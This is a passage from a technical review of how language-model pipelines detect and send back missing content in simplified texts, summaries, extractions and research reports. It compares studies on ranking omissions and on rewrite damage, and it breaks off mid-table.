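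Nandiraju and colleagues call the all-entities list the most effective and robust of the five, but it lost its lead on the summaries, where its cosine similarity was the lowest of the five and only 0.0026 above the score with nothing sent back. They suggest that the word list did better on summaries because it captures finer detail. The reason may instead be that words the original repeats tend to be its main subjects, which a summary is likely to keep. BART also leaves out some content when it summarizes, so a fact the model restored to the full text may not reach the summary.

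### Ranking and quantity

The paper's abstract concludes that current tools can identify missing entities but "are not valuable in ranking them". Comparing the top three entities with all of them can't show this, because the lists differ in length as well as in how the items were chosen. Comparing the top three with three random entities shows the effect of ranking, and comparing many random entities with three random ones shows the effect of quantity.

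| Difference | Full text, cosine | Full text, ROUGE-1 | Summaries, cosine | Summaries, ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking: top three minus three random | +0.0126 | −0.0090 | −0.0110 | +0.0086 |
| Quantity: many random minus three random | +0.0335 | +0.0597 | +0.0106 | +0.0308 |

Ranking raised two of the scores and lowered the other two, each by about 0.01. With 50 texts and no significance test, differences that small may be noise. Sending more items raised all four scores, and on full texts the effect was several times larger.

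Nandiraju and colleagues also compare all the missing words with the same number of random entities, and take the higher scores for the words as evidence that systematic selection beats random selection. On full texts, the cosine similarities differ by only 0.0023. The lists are also hard to compare, because an entity can be a phrase of several words. If a text had fewer missing entities than missing words, the random list would have contained every missing entity. We can't tell how often this happened, because the paper doesn't give the lengths of the lists.

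Even a perfect ranking might not have scored higher, because ROUGE-1 gives equal credit for every word. Suppose GPT-4 picks "ankle swelling" as the most important omission and a random draw picks "systolic pressure". Each choice restores two words, so the better choice scores no higher than the worse one. The result therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 cannot rank omissions.

A fair test of ranking needs someone to judge what is important. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on summaries of hospital stays. They trained a small model on past records to predict which sentences clinicians would carry over into their own summaries. For a new patient, the system ranks the sentences in the record and checks whether the model-written summary covers the highest-ranked ones. They compared it with an otherwise similar pipeline that used GPT-5-mini to score importance. For each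 of 25 hospital stays, two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked omissions from each system without knowing which system had found them. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary from the trained ranking and 3.3 from GPT-5-mini's.

The reviewers saw the same number of candidates from each system, so quantity can't explain the difference. Ranking can therefore matter, at least when the ranker has learned from what clinicians include. But OmitEHR only flags omissions, so the study doesn't show whether a better ranking leads to a better rewrite.

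### How undoing the simplification raises the score

Nandiraju and colleagues openly state their main assumption that a text more similar to the original contains more complete information. But a simplified text is supposed to use different words from the original. A model can raise both scores by turning plain language back into jargon, and the original text, with no simplification, would score highest.

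The blood-pressure example shows how large this effect can be. The source has 32 different words, the simplification has 28, and they share 14, so ROUGE-1 is $28/60$, or 0.47. Suppose a revision keeps the first two sentences of the simplification and restores both lost facts in plain language:

> The drug lowered blood pressure by 9 points more than the dummy pill did. Six people stopped taking the drug because their ankles swelled.

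The score rises to 0.54. Now suppose a different revision restores neither fact but brings back the technical terms:

> The trial enrolled 120 adults with hypertension. Half took amlodipine for twelve weeks, and half took a placebo. Systolic pressure fell more in the amlodipine group.

This version scores 0.79, although a patient would learn less from it and find it harder to read. Cosine similarity should drop less when a text is paraphrased, but it also rises when the text returns to the original wording.

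Other evidence counts against ROUGE as a measure of quality. *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 automatic measures with human ratings of more than 1,500 summaries. Measures based on shared words, including ROUGE, correlated weakly or even negatively with the ratings. These were summaries rather than simplifications, but word overlap seems unlikely to work better for simplification, which requires changing the words.

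Nandiraju and colleagues didn't measure readability or test the texts on readers. They also didn't report the incorporation rate, the share of listed items that the new version includes. We therefore can't tell how much of the 0.149 gain in ROUGE-1 came from recovered facts and how much from recovered jargon.

Google Research's *Making complex text understandable* describes a simplification loop that checks for both problems. One prompt rates readability from 1 to 10, and a separate step compares the claims in the original and simplified texts to find lost, added and distorted information, weighting each error by its severity. A revision that recovers a fact by returning to the original jargon should gain on one score and lose on the other. The loop uses the scores to improve the simplification prompt, so an omission in one text can lead to better versions of later texts. Guidroz, Ardila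 and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Lossless Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension*, tested the resulting system in a randomised study with 4,563 participants and 31 texts. The health-text experiment has no comparable test on readers.

### What the experiment does establish

The controls have weaknesses too. The "random" conditions send back items that the detector had listed as missing, so they apply the same treatment with fewer items. A stricter control would send back terms that the simplified text already contains. The experiment also has no condition in which the model must make the simplified text more complete using the original but no list of missing items. Some of the improvement might come just from a second attempt with the original at hand.

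The condition with three random entities gives a rough idea of how much a second attempt alone contributes. The model had the same prompt and original text as when it received all the entities, but only three items to add. Compared with no insertion, cosine similarity on full texts rose by 0.016 and ROUGE-1 by 0.039. Sending all the entities added a further 0.053 and 0.110. About three-quarters of the total gain came with the longer list, so a second attempt alone probably can't account for it.

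GPT-4 evidently used the lists, and longer lists brought the texts closer to the originals. The experiment doesn't show that readers got better texts or that ranking is useless. The loop also ran only once, with no check afterwards, so it is unknown whether the rewrite lost anything the first simplification had kept.

Whether to send back everything also depends on the detector. It would be a bad idea with a list like Fox and colleagues' unfiltered one, which almost every clean clinical note failed.

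Nandiraju and colleagues published the work in the proceedings of an August 2025 conference. They proposed combining the two lists, trying other ways of ranking, and adjusting how many items to send. They appear not to have published a follow-up, so the result still covers only one model, from 2023.

### Sending back relations

A term such as "amlodipine" doesn't identify which fact about the drug is missing. In *Towards Robust Synthetic Data Generation for Simplification of Text in French*, Tsourakis (2025) sends the model relations instead, each with a subject, a relation and an object. In the blood-pressure example, one might be "amlodipine, causes, ankle swelling".

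GPT-4o extracts the relations from an original sentence and from its simplified version, then compares the two lists, matching relations even if they are worded differently. If the simplified version is missing any relations, GPT-4o rewrites the sentence using a prompt that lists them. Tsourakis tested this procedure on 100 sentences from French Wikipedia, allowing up to two corrections after the first draft. In half of the runs, the correction prompt also included the surrounding text and a summary of the article.

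| | First draft | After one correction | After two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with no relation missing, extra context | 9 | 27 | 30 |
| Sentences with no relation missing, no extra context | 9 | 31 | 34 |

The first correction fixed 18 of the 91 incomplete sentences with the extra context and 22 without it. The second fixed only three in each case. Tsourakis suggests that the second fixed fewer because it also included feedback on how simple the text was, so the model had to add content and simplify at the same time.

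Unlike the health-text experiment, this one included a check of whether the text stayed simple. GPT-4o rated the simplicity of the simplified passages from 0 to 1, and the median was between 0.86 and 0.88 in all three rounds. Scores on SARI, which compares the words a system adds, keeps and deletes with a human-written simple version, stayed at about 43. By these measures, the corrections added relations without making the text harder. But the same model extracted the relations, compared them, rewrote the sentences and rated their simplicity, and no human readers checked the results.

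About two-thirds of the sentences still failed after both corrections. This may be partly because the test was very strict, since a sentence passed only if it kept every relation. The simplifications never kept some kinds of relation, such as alternative names for the same thing, which a human editor might also leave out for young readers.

### Sending back questions

A loop can also send the model questions that the draft doesn't answer. The model can respond to "Why did some patients stop treatment?" by writing about swollen ankles in plain language, so there is less pressure to restore jargon.

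Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongSumEval*, use questions to improve summaries of long documents. A model writes 6 to 12 questions about the source, tries to answer them from the summary, and sends back those it can't answer. It also writes questions about the summary and compares the answers with those in the source, which gives a score for factual consistency. If coverage is high enough but consistency is not, the loop sends back the inconsistent facts with their correct answers. The average scores before and after refinement were:

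| Source texts | Coverage before | Coverage after | Consistency before | Consistency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 0.549 | 0.767 | 0.820 | 0.875 |
| CNN news articles | 0.632 | 0.737 | 0.757 | 0.807 |
| Daily Mail news articles | 0.644 | 0.701 | 0.785 | 0.786 |
| Long scientific papers | 0.532 | 0.586 | 0.778 | 0.732 |
| Biomedical papers | 0.535 | 0.725 | 0.762 | 0.796 |

Coverage rose in every collection, but consistency fell by 5.9 percent on the long scientific papers. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a model that has to cover more of a long document may add loosely related material that doesn't belong.

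The coverage gains may be overstated, because the same detector provides both the feedback and the final score. The researchers ran it with almost no randomness, so it probably generated much the same questions both times. Human evaluators judged that only 60 percent of the question sets covered every key aspect a summary should address, so a summary could answer every question and still leave out something important.

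Brach, Koštáľ and Galke Poech (2025), in *Chain of Summaries*, use a stricter test. They divide the questions about a document into three groups. The first guides the rewriting, the second helps choose the best version, and the third is kept for the final score. The score measures how closely the answers that a model gets from the summary match the correct ones. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with source documents, the scores on unseen questions improved for all three models:

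| Model | Ordinary summary | After the loop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.48 | 0.60 |

GPT-4o-mini scored only 0.76 with the full documents, so it did better with its refined summaries than with the sources. On SQuAD, where the answers come from specific passages, refinement didn't raise its score above 0.27.

In one of their comparisons, Qwen received up to 50 unanswered questions at once. Its score on the questions that guided the rewrite rose from 0.23 to 0.53, but its score on unseen questions fell from 0.48 to 0.39. Without the unseen questions, the loop would have appeared to work very well. Sending one question at a time over ten rounds raised the score on unseen questions to 0.58. That setup also produced ten versions to choose from instead of one, which may explain part of its advantage.

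Brach and colleagues wrote these summaries mainly for other language models, and a human reader might not like them. Their Sherlock Holmes example begins normally but turns into a string of unconnected facts, including "He fails to recognize unimportant facts." It also states that *The Hound of the Baskervilles* features Holmes's return after death, but Conan Doyle set that novel before Holmes's supposed death.

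LLM-ReSum is a loop that rates a summary for clarity, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and sends back the low ratings with short explanations. In tests, human evaluators preferred the refined summary in 89 percent of cases, and coverage improved by up to 39 percent on summaries that were initially poor. Because the feedback addresses all four qualities, the evaluators' preference can't be credited to restored content alone.

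Trienes and colleagues propose recovering lost content without rewriting the simplified text. Their system presents the missing information as questions and answers alongside it, so the text stays as simple as it was, and a reader who wants to know about side effects can look at that question. This avoids the risk of damaging the draft, but it depends on the reader choosing to read the extra material.

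### Asking for another pass

Some systems that extract information from documents ask the model to look again without giving it a list of missing items. A well-known example is GraphRAG, which Edge, Trinh and colleagues built to answer questions about large document collections (*From Local to Global*, 2024). GraphRAG uses a model to extract people, organisations and other entities from each piece of text, and the relations between them, then joins these into a network.

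Edge and colleagues found that longer pieces gave poorer results. On one dataset, GPT-4 extracted almost twice as many references to entities when the pieces were 600 tokens long as when they were 2,400. Longer pieces need fewer calls to the model, though, so they added a step called *gleaning* to recover what the model had missed:

1. The model extracts entities from a piece of text.
2. It receives its own list and has to answer yes or no to whether it found them all. A setting prevents any other reply.
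3. If it answers that some are missing, the system adds the statement "MANY entities were missed in the last extraction", and the model continues its list.
4. The check repeats up to a set number of times.

The feedback doesn't identify any of the missing entities. It can still work because the source is in the prompt, so the model can find on a second reading what it missed on the first. With gleaning, Edge and colleagues could use larger pieces of text without extracting fewer entities.

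*post-graph-rag* (2026) describes a similar extraction step, in which the model receives the entities and relations it has already found and is asked to add only the missing ones. With Llama-3.3-70B and 40 pieces of text from Wikipedia, the step raised the number of relations from 321 to 450 and entities from 403 to 447, and required one extra call per piece.

The same test also introduced a step that merges different names for the same entity, so the numbers don't isolate the effect of the second pass. Merging should mostly reduce the counts, so it is unlikely to have caused the increase. The counts also don't show how many of the new relations are correct, which is a bigger problem. The system rejects malformed entries and vague relations such as "associated with", but a well-formed false relation could pass. GraphRAG's prompt carries a similar risk because it states that many entities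 are missing, even if the model missed only one or two.

Extraction has an important advantage over simplification and summarisation because a program can add new items to the old list without changing the earlier ones. In the health-text experiment, the model had to regenerate the whole text to add even three terms, and it could change any sentence in the process.

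## Choosing which missing items to send back, and how many

In a loop that rewrites prose, every item sent back takes up space and makes the model more likely to change sentences that were fine. Ranking the items matters most when the text has a length limit, because adding one item then means leaving out another. It also matters when some items are much more important than others, and when the detector gives false alarms that a good ranking would place lower on the list. If none of this applies, the loop can send the whole list.

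In the health-text experiment, sending back the three missing items that GPT-4 ranked highest worked no better than sending back three random ones. But the scores didn't account for the items' importance, so the result doesn't show how well a model can rank them.

### What models keep when space runs out

*Salience* is how important a piece of information is to a text or its reader. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes and colleagues (2025) studied it by having 13 models summarize the same documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. They assumed that each model would drop the least important content first as the summaries got shorter.

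To track which information the summaries kept, the researchers had GPT-4o write questions that most documents of a given type answer, such as "What was the main intervention used in the study?" They grouped questions with the same meaning and used one from each group. A smaller model answered each question from the full document and split the answer into short claims. Another checked which claims the summary supported. A question's score is the share of its claims that the summary supports, so a question with three of four claims supported scores 0.75.

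A question that scores well even in very short summaries is one the model treats as important. Ten-word summaries of medical trials still included the study's focus and the condition treated, but the study design and the statistical significance of the results mostly appeared only in summaries of 100 words or more.

The researchers also asked the models directly to rate the importance of each question from 1 to 5, and 18 experts did the same. They compared the results using rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match and about 0 when they are unrelated:

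| Comparison | Average of the models | Best model | Random summaries or ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a model keeps, from run to run | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| A model's ratings, from run to run | 0.45 | 0.76 | −0.05 |
| Its ratings and what it keeps | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| Its ratings and the experts' ratings | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| What it keeps and the experts' ratings | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

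The 0.98 overstates how consistent the models are because it comes from scores averaged over many documents, and even random summaries reached 0.92. A stricter, claim-by-claim comparison between runs gave an agreement of about 0.80 on the medical trials and 0.75 on the other texts, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. This is still high, and much more consistent than the ratings.

The content the models kept matched the experts' ratings barely better than random summaries did. All three physicians gave the question about significant statistical results in medical trials a 5, and the model rated it 4.0, but its summaries implied a rating of 2.5. The physicians rated recommendations for the future 2.0, while the summaries implied 4.6. One physician objected that readers should draw such conclusions themselves.

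The low correlations with experts are partly due to the experts, who often disagreed with one another. GPT-4o-mini's figures make this clear:

| Texts | Documents | Experts with one another | Model's ratings with experts | What the model keeps with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts of medical trials | 200 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Related-work sections, language technology | 185 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
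| Discussion sections, astrophysics | 106 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Meeting transcripts | 90 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

On every type of text, the model's ratings agreed with the experts' at least as well as the experts' agreed with one another, but its summaries did worse than its ratings.

This suggests that if a loop asks a model for its "top three", the answer may change from one run to the next and may not match what the model would keep in a summary. The mismatch isn't necessarily a fault, because the model has already left out the missing items, and a ranking that followed its summarizing habits exactly would tend to put the items most useful to the loop last.

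The study leaves open whether a top three is better than chance. The models rated general questions about a type of document, not specific facts missing from a draft, and the GPT-4 version in the health-text experiment was not among the 13 tested. All 13 date from 2024 or earlier, and the stronger ones gave steadier ratings, so newer models may rank better.

### Everything, or only a few

The main argument for sending everything is that the model can't be expected to restore an item that isn't on its list. In the health-text experiment, longer lists raised every score. A cut-off of three can also discard a lot of good candidates, as the clinicians' review of hospital summaries by Lin and colleagues shows. The table gives the share of candidate omissions that at least one of two clinicians confirmed:

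| Ranking | Top candidate | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from clinicians' summaries | 48.0% | 61.3% | 64.0% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5-mini's | 52.0% | 44.0% | 38.4% | 33.2% |

The two rankings differ by one hospital stay out of 25 when only the top candidate is counted, but the learned ranking was clearly better for the top three. Its top ten candidates were about as accurate as its top three. The top ten included 5.6 confirmed omissions per summary and the top three included 1.8, so stopping at three would have left out most of them.

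A full list of missing items can be long, which is a reason to send back only some of them. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a system that scores each source sentence for its importance and for how likely the summary is to lack it. The system flags a sentence only if both scores are high enough. They set the two thresholds together, using labelled examples, so that the system should miss no more than 15 percent of a document's omissions on average.

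The system caught about 90 percent of omissions, but it flagged between 26 and 72 percent of the source sentences to do so, depending on the type of document. For one hospital's discharge summaries, it flagged an average of 236 of 359 source sentences, while the summary itself had about 36. Most of these flags were correct according to the labels, which marked 61 percent of the source sentences as both important and missing. A summary can't include them all, so a label that only separates important from unimportant is too coarse to guide the rewrite. For recorded consultations, the system flagged only 15 sentences per document, but the published rates imply that about two-thirds of those flags were false alarms.

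In a loop, each false alarm adds another instruction, and long lists of instructions cause problems. *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark of how well models follow the instructions given to software agents, found that performance generally fell as the number of constraints grew. In the *Chain of Summaries* experiment, using one question at a time worked better than using up to 50 at once. The next section covers how naming several items at once affects the rest of a report.

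False alarms also have more than one cause. When clinicians rejected a candidate from Lin and colleagues' learned ranking, they called it unimportant in 82 percent of cases and already covered in 37 percent, sometimes giving both reasons. Better paraphrase matching would therefore remove only a minority of the false alarms.

### Adding detail without adding length

Fixing the length of the output makes the choice of missing items explicit. *From Sparse to Dense* (Adams, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023) introduces *Chain of Density*, a prompt for GPT-4. The model first writes a vague summary of a news article in about 80 words. It then repeatedly names one to three entities missing from the summary and rewrites it at the same length to include them, until there are five versions. Each new entity must be relevant to the main story, specific, absent from the previous version and present in the article.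 The model must make room by compressing and merging sentences, without dropping any earlier entity.

Four readers each chose the best of the five versions for 100 articles:

| Version | Tokens | Entities | Entities per token | First-place votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 6.4 | 0.089 | 8.3% |
| 2 | 67 | 8.7 | 0.129 | 30.8% |
| 3 | 67 | 9.9 | 0.148 | 23.0% |
| 4 | 69 | 10.8 | 0.158 | 22.5% |
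| 5 | 72 | 12.1 | 0.167 | 15.5% |

The second version received the most votes, but 61 percent of the votes went to the third or later, and the median choice was the third. Adams and colleagues infer from this a preferred density of about 0.15, close to the 0.151 of human-written summaries and above the 0.122 of GPT-4's ordinary summaries.

This is weak evidence for an exact figure. The readers were four of the paper's authors, and their agreement was only 0.112, where 0 means chance agreement. They did not compare the five versions with the human or ordinary summaries, and the first version was bound to do badly because the prompt told GPT-4 to pad it. The results do suggest that readers want some added detail and that adding more eventually stops helping.

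Readers' preferences also depended on which details were included. For a football story, they preferred the denser version, which added the opposing team and its goal scorers. For a story about a cyberattack on a television network, they preferred the version without the network's audience figures and business partner. GPT-4 chose the entities and compressed the text in one process, so the experiment can't show how much a better choice of entities would have helped.

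### Giving omissions different weights

In *MED-OMIT*, Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023) try to quantify the importance of each fact missing from a medical summary. They have GPT-4 list the facts in a consultation, find those the summary omits, and grade each as critical, important or other, with penalties of 1, 0.5 and 0.1. In one example, a patient complains of tiredness. Omitting her low haemoglobin, which could explain it, carries a penalty of 1, while omitting the two cheeseburgers she ate on a trip carries a penalty of 0.1.

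A fact can also earn a higher penalty by being hard to replace. If it is the only evidence of its kind for or against a possible diagnosis, it counts as 1, and if it is one of four facts pointing to the same underlying process, it counts as a quarter. The summary's total is

$$\sum_{f \in \text{omissions}} \max(i_f, u_f^0, \dots, u_f^k)$$

where $i_f$ is the penalty for importance and each $u_f$ is a penalty for uniqueness.

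Weighting omissions made little difference when Schumacher and colleagues compared models. GPT-4 omitted 3.7 facts per summary with a total weight of 2.4, and Llama 2 omitted 9.8 with a weight of 6.5. All eight models ranked in the same order with or without weighting, because the average omission weighed about the same for each model. An unweighted count can therefore be good enough for comparing models even when it is useless for deciding which items a loop should send back.

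The grades are less certain than they look. Doctors agreed with GPT-4's grade in 89.3 percent of cases, but they saw it before giving their own. When Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the same clinical details without guidance, agreement was 0.177, where 0 is again chance. With a written rubric for critical, supporting and peripheral facts, two graders reached 0.662. The models and the set of details also changed between the two tests, so the rubric may not account for all of the improvement. An independent clinician who used the rubric on 12 findings gave the same grade for nine and was one grade away on the other three. A loop's prompt for the "most important" items should probably define "important".

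Research on search systems uses a simpler division. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, divide the facts relevant to a query into *vital* ones, which a good answer must contain, and *okay* ones, which are worth having but not essential. Their main score counts only the vital facts:

$$V_{\text{strict}} = \frac{\text{vital facts the answer fully states}}{\text{all vital facts}}$$

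*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation of search-based answers that still uses this score. But models label a large share of facts vital. On the same queries, GPT-4o called 66 to 70 percent of its facts vital, compared with 59 to 61 percent for lists that people had written or edited. With so many vital facts, the label alone isn't enough to choose three. Automatic scores also ranked whole systems much as human assessors did, with a correlation of 0.887, but the average correlation for individual queries was only 0.490. The lower figure is the relevant one for a loop, because a loop works on one text at a time.

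### Twelve missing items

Suppose that a longer report of the invented blood-pressure trial contains twelve items that the simplified version lacks. Using MED-OMIT's weights, they might be:

- **Critical, 1 each:** the size of the fall in blood pressure, the ankle swelling, and a warning about taking the drug with a certain statin.
- **Important, 0.5 each:** the dose, the patients' ages, and the exclusion of people with heart failure.
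- **Other, 0.1 each:** the hospital, the funder, the recruitment dates, the make of the monitor, the statistical software and the registration number.

The weights add up to 5.1. The loop sends back three items, and the model restores all three. If $M$ is the set of missing items, $R$ the set of restored ones and $w_i$ the weight of item $i$, the weighted score is

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in R} w_i}{\sum_{i \in M} w_i}$$

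A good ranking selects the three critical items, and a poor one selects three from the last group. Three items drawn at random restore an average total weight of $3 \times 5.1/12$, or 1.275.

| How the loop chose three items | Unweighted score | Weighted score | Critical items restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good ranking | 25% | 58.8% | 100% |
| Chance, on average | 25% | 25.0% | 25% |
| Poor ranking | 25% | 5.9% | 0% |

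The unweighted score is the same in every row, so researchers who used it in an experiment would conclude that ranking makes no difference. A score based on shared words could even be higher for the poor ranking, if the monitor's name is longer than "ankle swelling".

The weighted result depends on the weights. If they were 1, 0.8 and 0.6, the good ranking would score 33.3 percent and the poor one 20 percent, both much closer to chance. Whoever sets the weights therefore partly decides how much ranking appears to matter. They should set the weights before seeing what any ranking selects.

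### A fair test of ranking

An experiment could isolate the effect of ranking by making one list of missing items for each text, then sending back either the highest-ranked items or the same number chosen at random from that list. The source, draft, rewrite prompt and length limit would stay the same. Experts would weight the items in advance using a written rubric, without knowing how the model had ranked them.

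The main score would be the weighted share of the missing content that the new version contains. Readers who didn't know which version they had would also answer questions about the text and say which version they preferred, since a fact can be present and still be hard to find or understand. A third version, made from the lowest-ranked items, would test the score. If experts give the highest-ranked items more weight than the lowest-ranked ones, but the versions made from them score about the same, the score can't detect a good ranking.

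Such a test doesn't need to be very large if importance varies as much as in the example. There, the weighted score of a single random draw has a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the average score over 50 texts has a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The good ranking scores 34 points above chance. Real rankings would have a smaller lead, and rewriting and readers would add noise, but using several random draws per text would reduce some of the noise.

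Lin and colleagues' review came closest to this design. Because it did not include random selection, it shows that one ranking beat another but not whether GPT-5-mini's ranking beat chance.

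## Rewriting without losing what was already there

Once the feedback is chosen, the loop still has to apply it without damaging the rest of the text. Most loops have the model write out the whole text again, so it can shorten, reword or skip sentences that needed no change. Suppose each sentence in a 200-sentence report has a 99.5 percent chance of surviving a rewrite intact, independently of the others. A rewrite would then damage one sentence on average, and the chance of damaging none would be $0.995^{200}$, or about 37 percent.

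A rewrite that fixes one error can introduce another that is easy to miss. *PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) gives the example of a research paper with a made-up citation in its results section. A rewrite restores the right citation but also changes "12 layers" to "16 layers" in another section. The file still produces a normal-looking PDF, so nothing alerts the author. Yang scripted this mistake to illustrate the problem, so the example doesn't show how often models make it.

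### Five research agents, one request

In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often revision does this kind of damage. They tested deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. Their benchmark, Mr Dre, has 266 research questions from three collections. Each question comes with a rubric, an expert's weighted list of what a good report should contain. The average number of criteria per rubric ranges from 13 to 26, depending on the collection.

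A model acting as judge gives each criterion a score $s_i$ of 1 if the report covers it fully, 0.5 if partly and 0 if not at all. With $w_i$ as the weight, the coverage of the report is

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

After the first draft, the benchmark picks one unmet criterion at random, and a model turns it into the sort of request a user might make. The agent revises its report, and the judge scores it again. Two rates describe the result:

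- The *incorporation rate* is the share of requested criteria that the new report covers fully.
- The *break rate* is the share of criteria with a score above 0 before the revision whose score is lower after it.

The last three columns of the table give the change in coverage, in points, on each collection.

| Agent | Incorporation rate | Break rate | ResearchRubrics | Dr. Bench | ResearcherBench |
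|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 93.6% | 29.7% | −6.6 | −2.0 | −9.1 |
| Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research | 92.6% | 34.3% | −11.5 | −8.3 | −10.4 |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 93.0% | 38.6% | −11.5 | −5.3 | −8.7 |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.5% | −9.2 | −0.9 | −5.0 |
| DR Tulu | 90.3% | 23.5% | −2.7 | +2.5 | +1.0 |

The agents nearly always added what the user asked for, but they broke an average of 31 percent of what the report already covered. Every agent except DR Tulu ended with lower coverage on all three collections, and DR Tulu's coverage stayed roughly the same.

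Requests to change only style or layout also damaged the reports' content. The break rate averaged 21 percent, and coverage fell for every agent. In one case, feedback on a report about the software company Palantir asked only for more variety in sentence length. The rewritten passage on the company's history had livelier sentences but no longer mentioned Foundry, Palantir's product for commercial customers.

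The judge could have mistaken some reworded content for breaks. To check, two of the researchers reviewed 30 breaks and agreed with 95.8 percent of the judge's scores, so most of the breaks appear to be real.

### Twelve criteria out of twenty

Suppose a report fully meets 12 of 20 equally weighted criteria and misses the other eight, so its coverage is 60 percent, and a user asks for one of the missing items. With an incorporation rate of 90 percent and a break rate of 31 percent, the revision on average gains 0.9 criteria and damages $12 \times 0.31$, or about 3.7, of those already met.

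The cost depends on how bad the breaks are, because a fall from full to partial coverage also counts as one:

| | Gained | Lost | Criteria after revision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every break is a complete loss | 0.9 | 3.72 | 9.18 | 45.9% |
| Every break is from full to partial | 0.9 | 1.86 | 11.04 | 55.2% |

The report gets worse in both cases. For gains and losses to cancel out, the break rate would have to be 7.5 percent if the losses were complete, or 15 percent if they were partial. The average fall in Mr Dre was about 6 points, close to the partial-loss case. Many of the breaks may have been partial, or the rewrites may have met some criteria that nobody had asked for.

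The example also suggests why asking for several things at once might help. Five requests would bring in 4.5 criteria, and if the break rate stayed the same, the losses would still be at most 3.7. When Chen and colleagues put more unmet criteria into each message, coverage rose for every agent and incorporation stayed high. The break rate also fell, which doesn't follow from the arithmetic. They suggest that agents make less disruptive edits when they have more to fix, but they didn't test why. For reports like these, it seems better to send the missing items together than to request a full rewrite for each.

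### Later rounds and lost citations

Chen and colleagues also ran three revisions in a row on 75 of the questions, with one new request each time. They compared each agent with an ideal one that makes every requested addition and breaks nothing. By the fourth version of the report, OpenAI's agent was 9 points behind the ideal and Sonar was 26 points behind.

Some of the lost content was material that the user had specifically asked for. After Sonar's first revision, 90 percent of the requested criteria were fully met. By the fourth version, only 66 percent of all the requests made so far were still met, even though the earlier feedback was still in the prompt. This is about what would happen if the agent treated earlier fixes like any other part of the report. Suppose each fix goes in 90 percent of the time and each later revision breaks 30 percent of the fixes already made. The fourth version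 contains one new fix, one that has been through a further revision and one that has been through two, so the expected share is

$$0.9 \times \frac{1 + 0.7 + 0.7^2}{3} = 0.66$$

A loop that checks only the latest request would miss these losses. It needs to check the earlier ones again after every rewrite.

Citations got worse too. Chen and colleagues found that after a single content request, the share of cited claims that the cited pages support fell by 4.0 to 26.7 points, depending on the agent and the collection. They left out Tongyi, whose training doesn't cover citations. Sonar did worst when the feedback only asked it to reflect on its report and revise it, with 68 percent of its new reports containing no citations. The break rate doesn't capture this damage, because a report can still cover a topic after losing the source for it.

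### Edit plans and a separate reviser

Chen and colleagues tried two remedies on two of the agents. In one, GPT-4.1 turned the user's request into a step-by-step edit plan, with an instruction to carry out only those steps and avoid rewriting the rest. In the other, a separate reviser took over from the research agent. The reviser was Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a fairly small open model that is good at following instructions, and it could run up to ten web searches. The results for content requests were:

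| Agent and method | Incorporation rate | Break rate | Change in coverage | Change in supported citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, request only | 91.9% | 29.6% | −3.7 | −22.2 |
| OpenAI, edit plan | 93.2% | 16.1% | +2.2 | −26.3 |
| OpenAI, separate reviser | 94.6% | 10.7% | +5.1 | −30.4 |
| DR Tulu, request only | 88.0% | 25.6% | +0.6 | −4.1 |
| DR Tulu, edit plan | 88.0% | 14.1% | +3.4 | +1.3 |
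| DR Tulu, separate reviser | 92.0% | 9.5% | +5.8 | −8.4 |

The reviser cut the break rate by almost two-thirds for both agents and turned OpenAI's loss of coverage into a gain. So a model that is good at research is not necessarily the best one to edit the result. But citations came out worse with the reviser than with the plain request, so a loop that uses a reviser needs a separate citation check. The plan and the reviser both helped less with requests about style and layout. For OpenAI's agent, the break rate on these requests fell from 19.1 percent to 14.5 percent with the plan and 16.8 percent with the reviser.

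The agents and models in these tests date from 2025, and newer ones may preserve more. In a small trial of ten questions, a stronger model still had the problem. OpenAI's agent running on o3 broke 19.1 percent of criteria after a content request and lost 11.3 points of coverage. Mr Dre also has no penalty for length, so a reviser that keeps everything and adds a paragraph for each request would score well even if the report became tiresome to read. Sonar had the highest initial coverage, but its reports were about twice as long as the others'.

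### Feedback on how the research was done

Feedback can point out a weakness in the research behind a report instead of naming a missing fact. In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model studied which rubric criteria a report met or missed, then wrote advice on two or three themes. The model could suggest what to investigate further and what kinds of sources to look for, but the agent had to find the facts itself.

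The feedback on a report about detecting deepfakes was to replace the general survey with specific detection systems, and the policy summaries with the text of the laws. The report's score rose from 50 to 79 after one revision, which added the EU AI Act's formal identifier and compliance date but dropped a statistic on gender-related harm.

Sabharwal and colleagues tested three models in LangChain's agent on 50 tasks. Scores are weighted by the importance of the criteria, and the last two columns describe the second revision:

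| Model | First draft | After one revision | After two revisions | Criteria gained and lost | Five-word sequences kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
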